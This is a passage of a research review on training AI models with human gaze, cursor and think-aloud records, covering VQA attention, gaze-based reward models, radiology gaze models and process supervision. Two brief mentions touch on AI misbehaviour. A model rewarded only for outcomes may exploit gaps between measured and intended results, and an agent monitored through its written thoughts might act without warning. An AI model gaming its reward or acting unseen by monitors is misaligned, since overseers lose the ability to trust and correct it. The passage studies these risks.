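But GQA's labels come from a program, not from people's behavior. The program generated the questions from a list of the objects in each picture, so it could also list the objects relevant to each question. The largest gain in the VisFIS experiments, 7 points over the original model, likewise came from computer-generated scenes with exact labels. Reich and Schultz found no consistent benefit when they applied their corrections to VQA-HAT. They caution that its questions depend more on common sense and its pictures have less detailed labels, which made the corrections harder to apply. The replies therefore provide good evidence that models can learn from accurate labels of what matters in a picture, but weaker evidence that cursor records provide such labels.

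### Does human-like attention predict accuracy?

Sood and colleagues compared existing models with people instead of training models on human data. They recorded the gaze of 49 people as they read questions and looked at the pictures. There were nearly 4,000 questions, and three people saw each one. The gaze maps included most of what people needed to answer the questions. When two other people saw only the parts of the pictures that the maps marked, they answered 62.4% of questions correctly, compared with 63.9% for people who saw whole pictures.

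The researchers then measured how closely the attention weights of five models matched people's gaze on each question and picture. All five models were more likely to answer correctly when their attention to the words of the question was more like people's. Similarity in attention to the picture predicted accuracy in only three of the models, and only narrowly in one of those.

Among the models, however, the most accurate one, at 70.2%, had the least human-like attention to pictures, and its attention to words had a slightly negative correlation with people's. The model whose attention to the words in the questions was most like people's got 66.0% right.

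Sood and colleagues concluded that more human-like attention to text would make models more accurate. Their results don't establish this, since a clearly worded question might make it easier both to attend to the right words and to answer correctly. To test their conclusion, researchers would have to compare models trained on people's gaze on the questions with models trained on shuffled gaze.

### Reward models with predicted gaze

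Researchers have also tried to use gaze to train language models. Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two responses people will prefer, then use its scores to train a language model. In *Seeing Eye to AI*, Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024) gave reward models information about gaze, such as how long readers would look at each word. They report that this method, GazeReward, improved the reward models' accuracy by more than 10%.

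The gaze information for those responses, however, came from other models that predict reading behavior from text, not from tracking anyone's eyes. Predicted attention can closely resemble human attention. *Exploring Human-like Attention Supervision in Visual Question Answering* (2017) describes a network trained on VQA-HAT whose maps had a correlation of 0.67 with people's, higher than the 0.62 between people. A network can achieve this by predicting what people have in common, which leaves out what was particular to one person's thinking.

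GazeReward's gaze predictors took only the prompt and response as input, which the reward model already had. Their predictions may have made useful patterns from reading research easier for the model to use, but they contained no information about how any particular annotator reached a decision. The abstract describes comparisons between language models, gaze predictors and ways of combining gaze with text, but these don't test whether shuffled predictions would have helped as much.

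Galliamov, Titov and Pershin (2025), in *Enhancing RLHF with Human Gaze Modeling*, used predicted gaze in the next stage, training the language model itself. In one method, they used a reward model like GazeReward's. In the other, they divided the reward for a response among its words (or parts of words) according to predicted reading time. If the whole response earns a reward R and the predicted reading time for word i is tᵢ, that word receives

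rᵢ = R × exp(tᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(tⱼ).

With the main training algorithm, both methods reached their final level about 1.5 to 2 times faster than standard training, but the final quality was similar. Galliamov and colleagues compared them only with standard training, which gives one reward for the whole response, and had no shuffled-gaze control. Chan and colleagues had earlier sped up training by dividing the reward among words according to the reward model's own attention, without human data. So dividing the reward may help however it is done.

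The size of the predicted differences adds to this doubt. Average gaze scores ranged from 0.01 (for the word "to") to 0.27 (for verbs). If the formula used scores on that scale, a verb would get only about 29% more reward than "to", which is close to an even split.

### Real gaze on model responses

In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) recorded real gaze during this kind of judgment. Twenty-four people each read 30 prompts with two responses each and picked the better response to each prompt. They didn't fixate on about half of the words, much like the cursor-tracked annotators in PreferRead.

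On average, people spent about 0.2 standard deviations longer per word on responses labeled as rejected. The labels came from the original dataset, so they didn't always match the reader's own choice. The preferred responses were also longer, and people may read longer texts faster. Still, the gaze data contained some information about preference.

The researchers found a smaller difference in predicted gaze, 0.12 standard deviations, using a predictor of the same design as one of GazeReward's. When they included only responses on which participants had agreed, the difference in real gaze rose to 0.26, but the difference in predicted gaze fell to 0.09 and was no longer statistically significant. The predictor was trained on only 800 sentences, and none of that data came from people judging responses. The researchers suggest using the new recordings to improve such predictors. They didn't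 train a reward model on the gaze data, so they didn't test whether real gaze would help one more than shuffled gaze.

### Language models tuned to reading times

Some researchers want models to predict how people read. Language models estimate the probability of each possible next word, and a word's surprisal measures how improbable it was. A word with a one-in-eight probability has a surprisal of 3 bits. People tend to spend longer on words with high surprisal, so researchers can adjust a model so that its surprisal matches reading times better.

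*Reverse-Engineering the Reader* (2024) compares this kind of tuning with a control that replaces the real reading times with random ones that have the same average and spread. Models tuned on real times became better at predicting reading times, while most of those tuned on random times became worse. Unlike HINT's gain, this improvement depended on the content of the human data, but the control doesn't show which part of that content mattered.

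Tuning also makes the models worse at predicting text. *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) used sentences that mislead readers at first, such as "The horse raced past the barn fell." After tuning, the models' surprisal matched people's slowdowns much better, even on sentences held back from training, and better predicted ordinary reading times. But for the smallest version of GPT-2, perplexity on a set of stories rose from 53 to 80, meaning the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 80 equally likely words instead of 53. The tuned models also did worse on a test of grammar. These declines were similar to those from tuning on ordinary reading times.

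A psychologist who wants a model of human readers might accept that drawback, but a developer who wants a model that writes well has less reason to.

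## Vision-language models trained on gaze recorded during reasoning

The models trained on VQA-HAT maps chose an answer from a fixed list, so researchers could teach them which parts of a picture mattered but not how to reason about those parts. Newer vision-language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can train them to give the coordinates of what each step refers to. A gaze record is an obvious source of training data because it is already a sequence of coordinates, but it contains no reasoning and omits anything people used without looking at it. To turn it into steps that a model can imitate, researchers have to add the reasoning and decide how to handle the missing evidence.

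### Recording people as they solve problems

Gabriel Sarch, Declan Campbell and colleagues, most of them at Princeton University, tracked the gaze of 58 people over 7,109 trials for *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze*. People answered a question about a chart in 2,312 trials, counted objects in 2,652 and searched a detailed picture in 2,145. One search question was which way the person in a yellow and blue shirt was facing.

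Participants sat about 90 centimeters from the screen with their chins on a rest. Several small objects in a picture could fall within the fovea at once, so participants could take them in during a single fixation. Participants could also zoom in around the point they were looking at and place markers there to keep track of what they had counted or searched.

These tools affect what the gaze record contains. Zooming in spreads details out, so people have to look at more of them directly, which probably makes the record more complete. Markers give people less to remember, so they have less reason to look back. But a marker lands wherever the person is looking, so some fixations were made to place a marker. Participants also thought aloud throughout, so the study can't show whether talking changed where they looked.

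### Turning fixations into reasoning steps

Sarch and colleagues gave each picture, its question and the list of fixations to a large vision-language model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, and asked it to write a reasoning trace with coordinates. They didn't give the model the correct answer, so it couldn't make up a justification for it. The model wrote 25 candidate traces per trial, then checked them so the researchers could discard those with wrong answers, contradictions or needless repetition.

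The researchers varied how closely the traces had to follow the person's gaze. Suppose they had recorded the coffee shopper, who looked at B's photograph but never at B's price.

- **Every fixation explained.** The annotating model would have to write a step about everything she looked at, including the photograph, and couldn't point to B's price.
- **A subset of fixations.** It could leave out the photograph and put the other steps in a different order, but it still couldn't point to B's price.
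- **Gaze as a flexible prior.** It could leave out the photograph and add B's price. The prompt described the fixations as a rough guide to where useful evidence might be, and told the model to trust the picture if the two disagreed.

Only the flexible version could include all the evidence that B is cheaper by weight. But it could produce the same argument no matter how she actually chose, so its traces are examples of valid reasoning and may not match what people thought.

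The researchers used three other conditions for comparison. In the raw-gaze condition, they skipped the annotating model and combined the fixation coordinates with the participant's own words. In the shuffled-gaze condition, the annotating model explained every fixation, but the fixations came from a different trial. In the no-gaze condition, the annotating model wrote a trace from only the picture and question.

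The researchers then fine-tuned a much smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, on each set of traces, using 6,411 trials for training and holding back the other 698. They then trained most of the resulting models further with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and earns a reward for good results. This stage used about 117,000 questions and no gaze data. Correct answers made up 95% of the reward and following the required format made up the rest, so the reward did not encourage a model to look where people look.

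### Accuracy and agreement with human gaze

The table shows accuracy averaged over six public tests, two for each kind of problem. Alignment, in bits per fixation, measures how well the coordinates in a model's reasoning match where people looked.

| Training traces | Accuracy after fine-tuning | Alignment after fine-tuning | Accuracy after reinforcement learning | Alignment after reinforcement learning |
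|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 55.5% | 0.46 | – | – |
| No gaze | 64.2% | 0.71 | 68.8% | 0.99 |
| Raw gaze with think-aloud | 50.2% | 0.96 | 63.3% | 1.02 |
| Every fixation explained | 55.9% | 1.04 | 65.3% | 1.03 |
| Every fixation explained, shuffled gaze | 55.8% | 0.01 | – | – |
| Subset of fixations | 62.8% | 0.82 | 67.3% | 0.99 |
| Gaze as a flexible prior | 65.3% | 0.84 | 68.8% | 1.15 |

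Fine-tuning on raw gaze made the model less accurate than it was before, and fine-tuning on an explanation of every fixation made almost no difference. Accuracy was the same whether the fixations came from the right trial or the wrong one. The random-cue result for HINT was similar, although real and random cues both helped in that case.

The flexible prior produced the most accurate fine-tuned model, which Sarch's group calls the Gaze-Guided Reasoner. But the no-gaze model, fine-tuned on traces that the annotating model generated without gaze data, was only 1.1 points behind. It achieved nearly nine-tenths of the Gaze-Guided Reasoner's improvement over the original model.

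The researchers also trained a model on flexible-prior traces with shuffled fixations, and it scored 63.4%. That is 1.9 points below the model trained with real gaze, so the content of the gaze record seems to have mattered a little. It is also 0.8 points below the no-gaze model, which suggests that misleading fixations slightly hurt performance. As in the VisFIS experiments, comparing real data with shuffled data may overstate how much the real data help.

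The no-gaze comparison is imperfect too, because the flexible-prior prompt also gave more detailed instructions about where to place coordinates. Together, the two comparisons suggest that real gaze added one or two points. This estimate is uncertain because the researchers' margins of error come from testing each model three times. Scores could vary more across several models trained in the same way.

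Most of the gain over the no-gaze model came from visual search, where accuracy rose from 49.9% to 52.9%. Accuracy rose by 0.7 points on counting and fell by 0.5 points on charts. This makes sense if gaze mainly shows a model where to look, since visual search mostly requires finding the right place.

### How the alignment score works

To calculate alignment, the researchers turn the coordinates in a model's reasoning into a map of where people are likely to look. They put a smooth hill of probability on each point and add a low, even background across the picture. If q(h) is the height of this map at a human fixation h, u is the height of a completely flat map, and there are N fixations, then

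alignment = (1/N) × Σ log₂(q(h)/u).

Suppose the map is four times as high as the flat one at three fixations and half as high at a fourth. These fixations contribute 2, 2, 2 and −1 bits, so the alignment is 1.25 bits per fixation. At a score of 0, the model's points predict gaze no better than a flat map, and at a score of 1 they make the places people looked twice as likely as the flat map does, using the geometric mean. The Gaze-Guided Reasoner scored 1.15 after reinforcement learning, or about 2.2 times as likely. Predicting half of a person's fixations from the other half gave a score of 1.97, or almost four times as likely.

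The researchers used 336 of the held-back trials to set the width of the hills and the strength of the background separately for each model, then calculated scores on the other 362. If a model's points are useless, this procedure can produce a nearly flat map, which explains why shuffled gaze scored almost exactly 0. The Gaze-Guided Reasoner still had higher alignment than the no-gaze model when both used the same settings.

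The score ignores order and duration, so a model that mentions the right places in reverse gets the same score, and a brief glance counts as much as a long look. It also uses the coordinates a model writes, which may not mark the parts of the picture its answer depends on. Sarch and colleagues show examples in which the model's internal attention is strongest near the coordinates it is writing, but a few examples can't establish that this usually happens or that the answer depends on those places.

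Separate analyses do take order into account. One compares the order of places in a trace with the order in which a person looked at them, correcting for how much the places themselves overlap. The Gaze-Guided Reasoner did better than the no-gaze model on this measure. But human gaze often has no clear order to match. On another measure, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse, a summary of half of a person's fixations scored only 0.19 against the other half. This is probably partly because people keep returning to places they have already looked at.

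### Why close imitation made models less accurate

Sarch and colleagues suggest that close imitation fails because people's gaze reflects limits on attention and memory that the models don't share. That is plausible, but other explanations are possible, and the experiment tests some of them better than others.

The annotating model's own skill explains much of the pattern. The small model did worst with raw gaze, which bypassed the annotating model, and did better the more freedom the annotating model had to choose its evidence. The no-gaze condition separates this skill from the value of gaze by showing how much the annotating model could teach without any human data. The written reasoning also mattered. The small model still reached 61.9% accuracy when trained on flexible-prior traces with the coordinates removed, compared with 58.6% when trained on traces with coordinates but no reasoning.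 Raw gaze was also at a disadvantage because participants varied greatly in how much they explained and the researchers didn't put these traces through the same quality checks.

Noise, such as small eye-tracker errors and occasional glances at irrelevant things, is a less likely explanation for the poor results from explaining every fixation. If noise had spoiled otherwise useful fixations, replacing every fixation with one from another trial should have made accuracy much worse, but it hardly changed. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers kept only traces that reached the right answer, and with shuffled fixations, those traces may have come from easier questions.

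Both the real and the shuffled versions required a step for every fixation, so the length of the traces could be the problem. Someone may fixate dozens of times while counting, and commenting on every fixation makes the reasoning long and repetitive. After reinforcement learning, the share of traces that went back over earlier observations was 54.8 percentage points higher in the model trained this way than in the original model. The trained model often got confused and stuck in loops. Explaining every fixation also hurt counting most, with accuracy of 53.1% compared with 63.1% when only a subset of fixations was explained. People can look at the same apple twice without counting it twice, but a model that writes a step for each look could lose track.

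Human memory limits would lead to the same loops, because a model that imitates people also copies the looks back they make when they forget something. To separate the effect of memory limits from that of trace length, researchers could remove only the repeated looks, or have the annotating model write equally long traces without gaze. The subset condition changed too many things at once to separate them. The annotating model could drop or reorder any fixations, and its prompt warned against loops and repeated counting. The subset condition's 6.9-point advantage shows that selective traces work better, but not which change helped.

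Unfixated evidence can't explain that advantage, because neither version could point to anything the person hadn't looked at. It could explain why the flexible prior did 2.5 points better than the subset, since only the flexible prior could add missing evidence. However, the gap might also come from how the annotating model wrote the traces. It wrote each flexible-prior trace in one step. For the subset, it first described what was at each fixation, then said how that related to the question, then wrote the trace, so an early mistake could carry over into the final trace.

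Even if the added evidence helped, people may not have used it themselves. Researchers could test this by hiding everything participants aren't looking at, so that the gaze record includes all the evidence they saw. If the gap between the subset and the flexible prior came from peripheral vision, it should then shrink.

Two other models, Gemma 3 4B and MiMo-VL-7B, gave the same ranking after fine-tuning. The flexible prior scored highest (43.6% for Gemma and 62.0% for MiMo), followed by the subset (41.4% and 60.0%) and explaining every fixation (36.6% and 55.4%). In Gemma, explaining every fixation also led to the lowest alignment, so training a model to imitate gaze closely doesn't always improve its alignment with human gaze.

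### What remains after reinforcement learning

After reinforcement learning, the flexible prior was no longer more accurate than the no-gaze model, and both scored 68.8%. Reinforcement learning also raised the no-gaze model's alignment with human gaze from 0.71 to 0.99, although that model had never learned from human gaze. The evidence needed to answer a question is in the same place for people and models, so a model can become more aligned with human gaze just by getting better at the task.

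The Gaze-Guided Reasoner still had higher alignment, and what it wrote about the pictures was more reliable. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol check one random coordinate and its attached claim in each of 1,500 answers per model. The claim was correct and the coordinate was on or near the right thing in 74.9% of the Gaze-Guided Reasoner's answers, compared with 70.5% for the no-gaze model. Two people who judged 100 of the answers agreed with GPT-6.1 Sol's combined verdict on claim and coordinate 84% and 86% of the time.

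This could help someone check a model's reasoning against the picture, even though the model's answers are no more accurate. But the comparison didn't include a model trained on shuffled gaze, so some of the improvement might come from the more detailed instructions about coordinates in the flexible-prior prompt.

The two models' written reasoning also differed. The Gaze-Guided Reasoner broke tasks into steps 18.7 percentage points more often than the original model and checked its results 6.6 points less often. The no-gaze model broke tasks into steps slightly less often than the original but checked its results 25.7 points more often. A language model produced these figures by classifying the written traces, so they describe what the models wrote, which may differ from how the models reached their answers.

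### Does the order of a radiologist's gaze help?

Radiologists dictate their findings while they look at an X-ray, so researchers can use the timing of the speech to match parts of the gaze record to particular findings. Two radiology models from 2026 also use the order in which radiologists looked at parts of the image. Only one of the two studies compares real gaze with shuffled and random gaze.

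In *Thinking with Gaze*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a general vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, on MIMIC-EYE, a dataset of chest X-rays with synchronized gaze and speech. They grouped the gaze data by spoken sentence because the tracker sometimes records no gaze during a single word, either because the person says it too quickly or because they blink. They divided each X-ray into small patches and identified the ones the radiologist had looked at most. They trained the model to produce four special tokens that predict these patches in the order the radiologist looked at them. The model then answers yes or no for each of 14 findings, without writing any reasoning.

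The table compares versions of this model. The MIMIC-EYE score is the percentage chance that the model ranks an X-ray with a given finding above one without it, so guessing would score 50. The other columns show accuracy on datasets the model was not trained on.

| Gaze used in training | MIMIC-EYE score | CheXpert accuracy | RSNA accuracy | SIIM-ACR accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.6 | 55.6% | 68.8% | 60.0% |
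| Heatmap without order | 87.5 | 58.4% | 71.1% | 58.4% |
| Random patches | 86.5 | 56.2% | 69.1% | 60.3% |
| Shuffled gaze | 88.5 | 59.3% | 74.0% | 61.6% |
| Original gaze | 90.2 | 62.5% | 76.6% | 64.1% |

Random patches gave about the same results as no gaze, so the gain, unlike HINT's, depended on the content of the gaze record. The shuffled version apparently kept the right patches for each X-ray but assigned them to the wrong tokens. It did better than no gaze and worse than the original order on every test, which suggests that both the locations and their order helped.

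But shuffling removes any regular order as well as the human one. If radiologists usually discuss the heart before the bones, one token can specialize in the heart and another in the bones, whereas with shuffled gaze each token's target is unpredictable. A fixed artificial order, such as top to bottom, might work just as well. Because the gaze is grouped by sentence, its order also partly reflects how radiologists organize their reports. Li and colleagues report only one result for each version, so it's unclear how much the scores vary between training runs.

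Lee, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing through experts' eyes*, describe the other model, GazeX. It has 2 billion parameters and learned from REFLACX, a set of 3,032 recordings of five radiologists reading chest X-rays. The researchers used 2,442 recordings for training and the rest for testing. For each finding a radiologist mentioned, they took the fixations from the preceding 2.5 seconds, grouped them into clusters and made a short video showing the clusters in order. GazeX learned to do three things:

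1. Predict where the radiologist looked for a given finding.
2. Reproduce the sequence of places in the videos.
3. Put shuffled videos back into the right order.

When GazeX was given the correct findings, its predictions of where radiologists had looked correlated with their actual gaze at about 0.63, both horizontally and vertically. A version of Qwen2-VL that had learned only the locations of the gaze clusters had correlations of 0.44 horizontally and 0.37 vertically. GazeX also answered 65.1% of questions about X-rays correctly, the highest overall score among the models compared.

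GazeX performed worse when Lee and colleagues left out any of its three training tasks, and the drops were largest for the tasks involving sequences. This shows that the tasks were useful, but removing one also takes away some of the model's training. They used shuffled gaze only as a problem for the model to solve and didn't train a comparison model on random or mismatched gaze, so we can't tell from their results how much of the improvement came from the radiologists' actual gaze.

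### Matching gaze to a finding

Matching a finding to the fixations just before a radiologist mentions it assumes that those fixations were about the finding. In *From Complete Scanpaths to Finding-Level Gaze Targets in Chest Radiography*, Lee, Go and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of matching fixations to findings, using 987 findings from REFLACX. They turned the gaze data into a map for each finding and checked whether the map's highest point fell inside the area a radiologist had marked as abnormal.

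With the gaze from an entire reading, this happened 40.6% of the time. A map of where that kind of finding usually appears, without any gaze data, reached 50.4%. Using only the gaze from 1.5 seconds before the relevant sentence until its end raised the gaze result to 62.1%. Adding the usual location and directional words such as "left" or "upper" raised it to 79.2%, and a small model that learned how much weight to give each fixation reached 82.5%.

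The researchers then replaced each gaze record with records from other patients with the same finding, described with the same location words. Accuracy fell by 28.2 percentage points. Gaze records therefore contain information about the particular X-ray, beyond the habits radiologists share. But the test covers only the location of reported findings, so it can't show how radiologists reached a diagnosis or what they took in at a glance. The researchers haven't yet tested whether better-matched gaze improves a model trained on it.

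Some other radiology models use where radiologists looked but not the order in which they looked. Riju, Anwar and colleagues (2025), in *Eyes on the Image*, trained a model's attention to match radiologists' gaze heatmaps. The model's F1 score, which accounts for both missed findings and false alarms, rose from 0.597 to 0.631, but Li's group found no such gain from heatmaps on MIMIC-EYE. Gaze data are also scarce. *Seeing Like Radiologists* (2026) reports a benefit from 1,711 gaze samples, only about 0.71% of its pretraining data.

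Researchers can collect far more data if they replace the eye tracker with a cursor. In *CheXthought* (Sharma, Long and colleagues, 2026), 501 radiologists and trainees in 71 countries explained their reasoning aloud while dragging a cursor over the parts of the X-ray they were describing. This produced 103,592 explanations of 50,312 X-rays. Sharma and colleagues report that models trained on these data identified diseases more accurately, but they caution that the cursor traces are not equivalent to gaze. The traces show what radiologists chose to point out while explaining, and the radiologists could edit the transcripts before submitting them.

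## Training models on the steps and thoughts people report

A radiologist who explains an X-ray aloud gives a model sentences to imitate as well as places to look. Some researchers want to record people this way on many other tasks, because they think models learn too little from finished answers. Whether this works depends partly on how developers use the records. They can grade whether each step is right without knowing how anyone thought, but if they train a model to reproduce people's thoughts, what the record leaves out matters.

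### The case for recording people at scale

Most training data is a product of human thinking, such as an article or an image label. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, warn that a model can copy such products by learning a shortcut, and then fail badly in unfamiliar situations. For example, an image classifier may call a cow on sand a camel because it has learned to rely on the background. They propose training models on evidence of how people reach their judgments, including brain recordings, gaze and other detailed behavior, and describe this as process supervision. They expect it to help most with tasks that people struggle to explain, such as avoiding a car accident, or that are hard to label, such as moral judgments.

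In one project, researchers collected people's judgments of which pictures were most alike and used them to fine-tune vision models. The models then learned new categories from fewer examples and coped better with unfamiliar kinds of images. Models trained on the parts of images that people had clicked as important relied less on fragile visual details, though the random-cue results for HINT raise the question of how much random clicks would have helped. In one attempt, fine-tuning language models on brain scans of people making moral judgments brought no benefit, possibly because there was too little data.

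In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) make a broader version of the argument. They asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all since replaced by newer models, to build a web app for practicing three chess endgames. The models wrote competent code for a board with draggable pieces, but often set up impossible positions. The researchers thought newer models might fix this fault. They argue that even a novice programmer would have checked that the app did its job, and that people do this kind of self-monitoring privately, so it rarely appears in online text. They use the term "cognitive dark matter" for abilities that shape behavior but are hard to infer from it.

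One proposal for capturing these abilities is to collect large amounts of three kinds of data: estimates from psychological models of behavior, brain recordings, and behavioral traces such as gaze, cursor movements and thinking aloud. What happens in someone's brain affects both the text they write and traces such as their gaze, so a model that learns from both should be able to infer what happens in the brain more precisely than from the text alone. The hope is that models trained this way will generalize better and make mistakes that people can anticipate.

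The argument assumes that Z contains "new non-redundant information". Gaze predicted from the text, as in GazeReward, doesn't meet this condition. Recorded gaze often does, but it can still mislead. The coffee shopper's gaze log shows that she never looked at B's price, but she may have used it through peripheral vision or memory. A learner that allows for this would assign a somewhat lower probability to her having used the price, while one that treats the log as a list of everything she used would assign a high probability to her not having used it, which may be false.

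The direct evidence for think-aloud data is also weaker than it appears. *Cognitive Dark Matter* states that such data have already been shown to help fine-tune AI systems, and cites *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024). But that study trained a model to predict whether each step of a solution was correct, and didn't use recordings of people thinking aloud. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola do treat the benefit of their proposal as an open question. They suggest collecting about 500 hours of data before deciding whether to expand, a figure based on the size of earlier neuroscience datasets that became widely useful.

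### Grading a step and imitating a thought

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, ran the best-known experiment on step grading. A model based on GPT-4 wrote solutions to competition-style mathematics problems, one step per line. People then marked the steps in order as positive (correct and useful), negative (wrong or unreasonable) or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. They produced about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The researchers used the labels to train a reward model that estimates the probability that each step is correct. A solution's score is the product of these probabilities, so three steps rated 0.95, 0.9 and 0.2 give a score of about 0.17.

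For each of 500 test problems, the researchers had this reward model choose the best of up to 1,860 solutions, and it chose a correct one 78.2% of the time. They also tested it on 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams. It chose a correct solution for 72.9% of these, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained only on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. The two reward models were trained on different sets of solutions, so the researchers also trained smaller ones on identical solutions, and step grading again gave better results. An earlier study of grade-school problems had found similar accuracy with both methods, though step grading needed less data.

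Lightman and colleagues think step grading works better because the model learns where a solution went wrong. They also consider it safer, and cite a 2022 essay, *Supervise Process, Not Outcomes*, by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of the research organization Ought. The idea is to reward good reasoning directly rather than using good outcomes as a proxy. A model rewarded only for outcomes may learn to exploit any gap between the outcome its developers measure and the one they want. But step grading requires someone who can recognize a good step, which is easier in algebra than in a business plan. Graders can also judge only the steps the model writes down.

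A model wrote the solutions, so none of this requires a record of human thought. Later projects have also automated the grading. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes Math-Shepherd, which has a model continue from a given step several times and rates the step by how often the continuations reach the right answer. LeanPRM itself gets its step labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs.

Hu and Clune (2023), in *Thought Cloning*, proposed imitating thoughts instead. Their agent has one component that writes a thought at each moment and another that chooses an action based on that thought. Training minimizes

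total loss = 2 × (loss on thoughts) + (loss on actions),

where each loss is larger the less probability the agent gives to the recorded thought or action. Hu and Clune hoped eventually to use online videos of people talking while they act, such as a Minecraft player who says they need wood for a shelter and then walks toward a tree.

They tested the method in BabyAI, a grid of rooms in which an agent follows instructions such as picking up a ball and putting it next to a box. The agent that imitated thoughts learned faster than one that imitated only actions. It also did better on tasks longer or more complex than its training tasks. An agent with nearly the same design but no training on thoughts did substantially worse, so the extra component can't explain the gain. They didn't train an agent on mismatched thoughts, so the comparison doesn't show how much the content of the thoughts mattered.

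The "thoughts" in this experiment came from a hand-written program, not from people. The program solved each task, and Hu and Clune translated its internal state into sentences such as "open red door to explore". The agent was therefore imitating a nearly complete account of the plan behind each action. When they gave the trained agent the program's thoughts, it solved almost every task. They concluded that learning from vast amounts of human thought would make agents much more capable, but people's commentary is a much less complete record of their plans than the program's was.

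The same difference limits their safety test. They stopped the agent whenever a forbidden action, such as touching a red object, appeared in its thoughts. This prevented nearly all such actions because the agent almost always stated an action in its thoughts before taking it. An agent trained on people who act without mentioning why might give no warning.

Hu and Clune acknowledge that online commentary is noisy, with remarks such as "please subscribe to my channel", but argue that large models have learned well from noisy data before. They also added random thoughts and actions to their own training data, and the method still worked. This is good evidence that the method can tolerate irrelevant remarks, but not that it can tolerate omissions, because what people leave out isn't random.

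### What an incomplete record teaches

Suppose a radiologist rates how suspicious X-rays look. She looks directly at a spot and sees the texture of the surrounding tissue in her peripheral vision. Call the appearance of the spot A and the texture B, both measured in points above or below average. Her rating rises by 0.4 for each point of A and by 0.6 for each point of B. Suspicious spots tend to occur in abnormal tissue, so B is 0.8 points higher on average for each extra point of A.

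Now suppose a developer trains a simple model on her ratings but gives it only what she looked at. Whenever A rises by a point, her rating rises by 0.4 because of A and, on average, by another 0.6 × 0.8 because of B. The model can't see B, so it credits the whole increase to A:

learned weight = 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.88.

Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. The table shows how far each rating is from average in three cases.

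| X-ray | A | B | Radiologist | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious spot, typical surroundings for such a spot | +5 | +4 | +4.4 | +4.4 |
| Suspicious spot, average surroundings | +5 | 0 | +2.0 | +4.4 |
| Average spot, abnormal surroundings | 0 | +5 | +3.0 | 0 |

On X-rays like those it was trained on, the model accounts for about 86% of the variation in her ratings if A and B vary by the same amount. If a hospital then uses it on patients for whom A and B are unrelated, its average squared error is larger than if it had given every X-ray the average rating (0.59 compared with 0.52, if A and B each have a variance of 1). The developer would have found no sign of this problem in the original data.

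More data wouldn't help, because a million X-rays would only make the estimate of 0.88 more precise. Collecting traces at scale averages out random errors, such as a stray glance or an off-topic remark, but it doesn't recover a cue that the record leaves out every time. The calculation is the same if the trace is speech and B is something the radiologist never mentions.

The calculation wouldn't apply to a model that sees the whole X-ray and learns from her ratings. As long as A and B don't always move together, it could learn weights close to 0.4 and 0.6 even if no trace mentions B. A model trained on biopsy results would learn whatever weights best predict disease, which might be better than hers. The Gaze-Guided Reasoner was in a similar position because it saw the whole image and most of its reward in reinforcement learning came from correct answers. There is also no bias if B is unrelated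 to A. A model that sees only A would then learn the correct 0.4, but its predictions would be less accurate.

The bias can return if training discourages the model from using B, for instance by penalizing it for relying on parts of the image that the radiologist didn't look at directly. The developer might intend this to prevent shortcuts like the one that made a model mistake a cow for a camel. But if the radiologist was using peripheral vision to take in those parts, the penalty removes good evidence and makes the model rely more on the remaining evidence.

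A record can also be incomplete because it contains no mistakes. Early versions of Hu and Clune's agent did well in training but often got stuck in testing, switching between wrong plans. They had learned only from the solver's perfect thoughts and had never practiced recovering from a bad one. Hu and Clune fixed this by gradually making the agent act on its own thoughts during training. Models trained on recordings of experts doing easy tasks could have the same problem.

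### Do the imitated steps have to be right?

Even a record that ends in a wrong answer could be worth training on if recovering from mistakes is useful to imitate. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) tested this with Countdown, a game in which players combine numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. They trained two small language models by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct solutions. Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60% accuracy and Llama-3.2-3B about 30%.

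From the start, Qwen checked its results and abandoned failing approaches more often than Llama did. The researchers had another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write solutions that showed these habits, and fine-tuned Llama on them before reinforcement learning. Llama then improved about as much as Qwen. It did equally well when the example solutions showed the habits but were all wrong. Examples with no reasoning, or with placeholder text of the same length, left Llama at about 30 to 35%.

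This supports the idea that records of people working through problems could be useful even when those people fail. But Gandhi and colleagues used a model's imitation of human habits, not recordings of people. They also trained on the wrong solutions before a stage that rewarded right answers, and that stage could strengthen useful habits and remove bad steps. A model trained only to imitate wrong solutions would not get that correction.

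In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) went further and trained models on steps from the wrong problem. The models learned from scratch to find paths through mazes. Some trained on logs of A*, a standard search algorithm, exploring each maze. Others trained on logs swapped between mazes (a shuffled-trace control) or on no logs at all. On mazes of the kind used in training, models trained without logs solved 10.0%, those trained on correct logs 79.9% and those trained on swapped logs 83.3%. With a different kind of training maze, models trained on swapped logs solved 89.1% and those trained on correct logs 56.2%.

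On these mazes, the models did better when they wrote something in the right format before answering, even if it described another maze. This may be because each extra word gives a model another round of computation, or because a consistent format is easier to learn. Valmeekam and colleagues favor the second explanation, because accuracy fell when they swapped a small share of the logs and recovered as they swapped more.

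The result doesn't hold for every task. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, trained small models on artificial word problems in which a program can check every step. A typical problem asks how many organs a salt marsh contains, given facts about its manatees. The training problems took up to 15 operations, and the tests also included longer ones. In the table, "first 10% scrambled" means that the words in the first tenth of each solution's sentences were in random order. Always answering zero would score about 15%.

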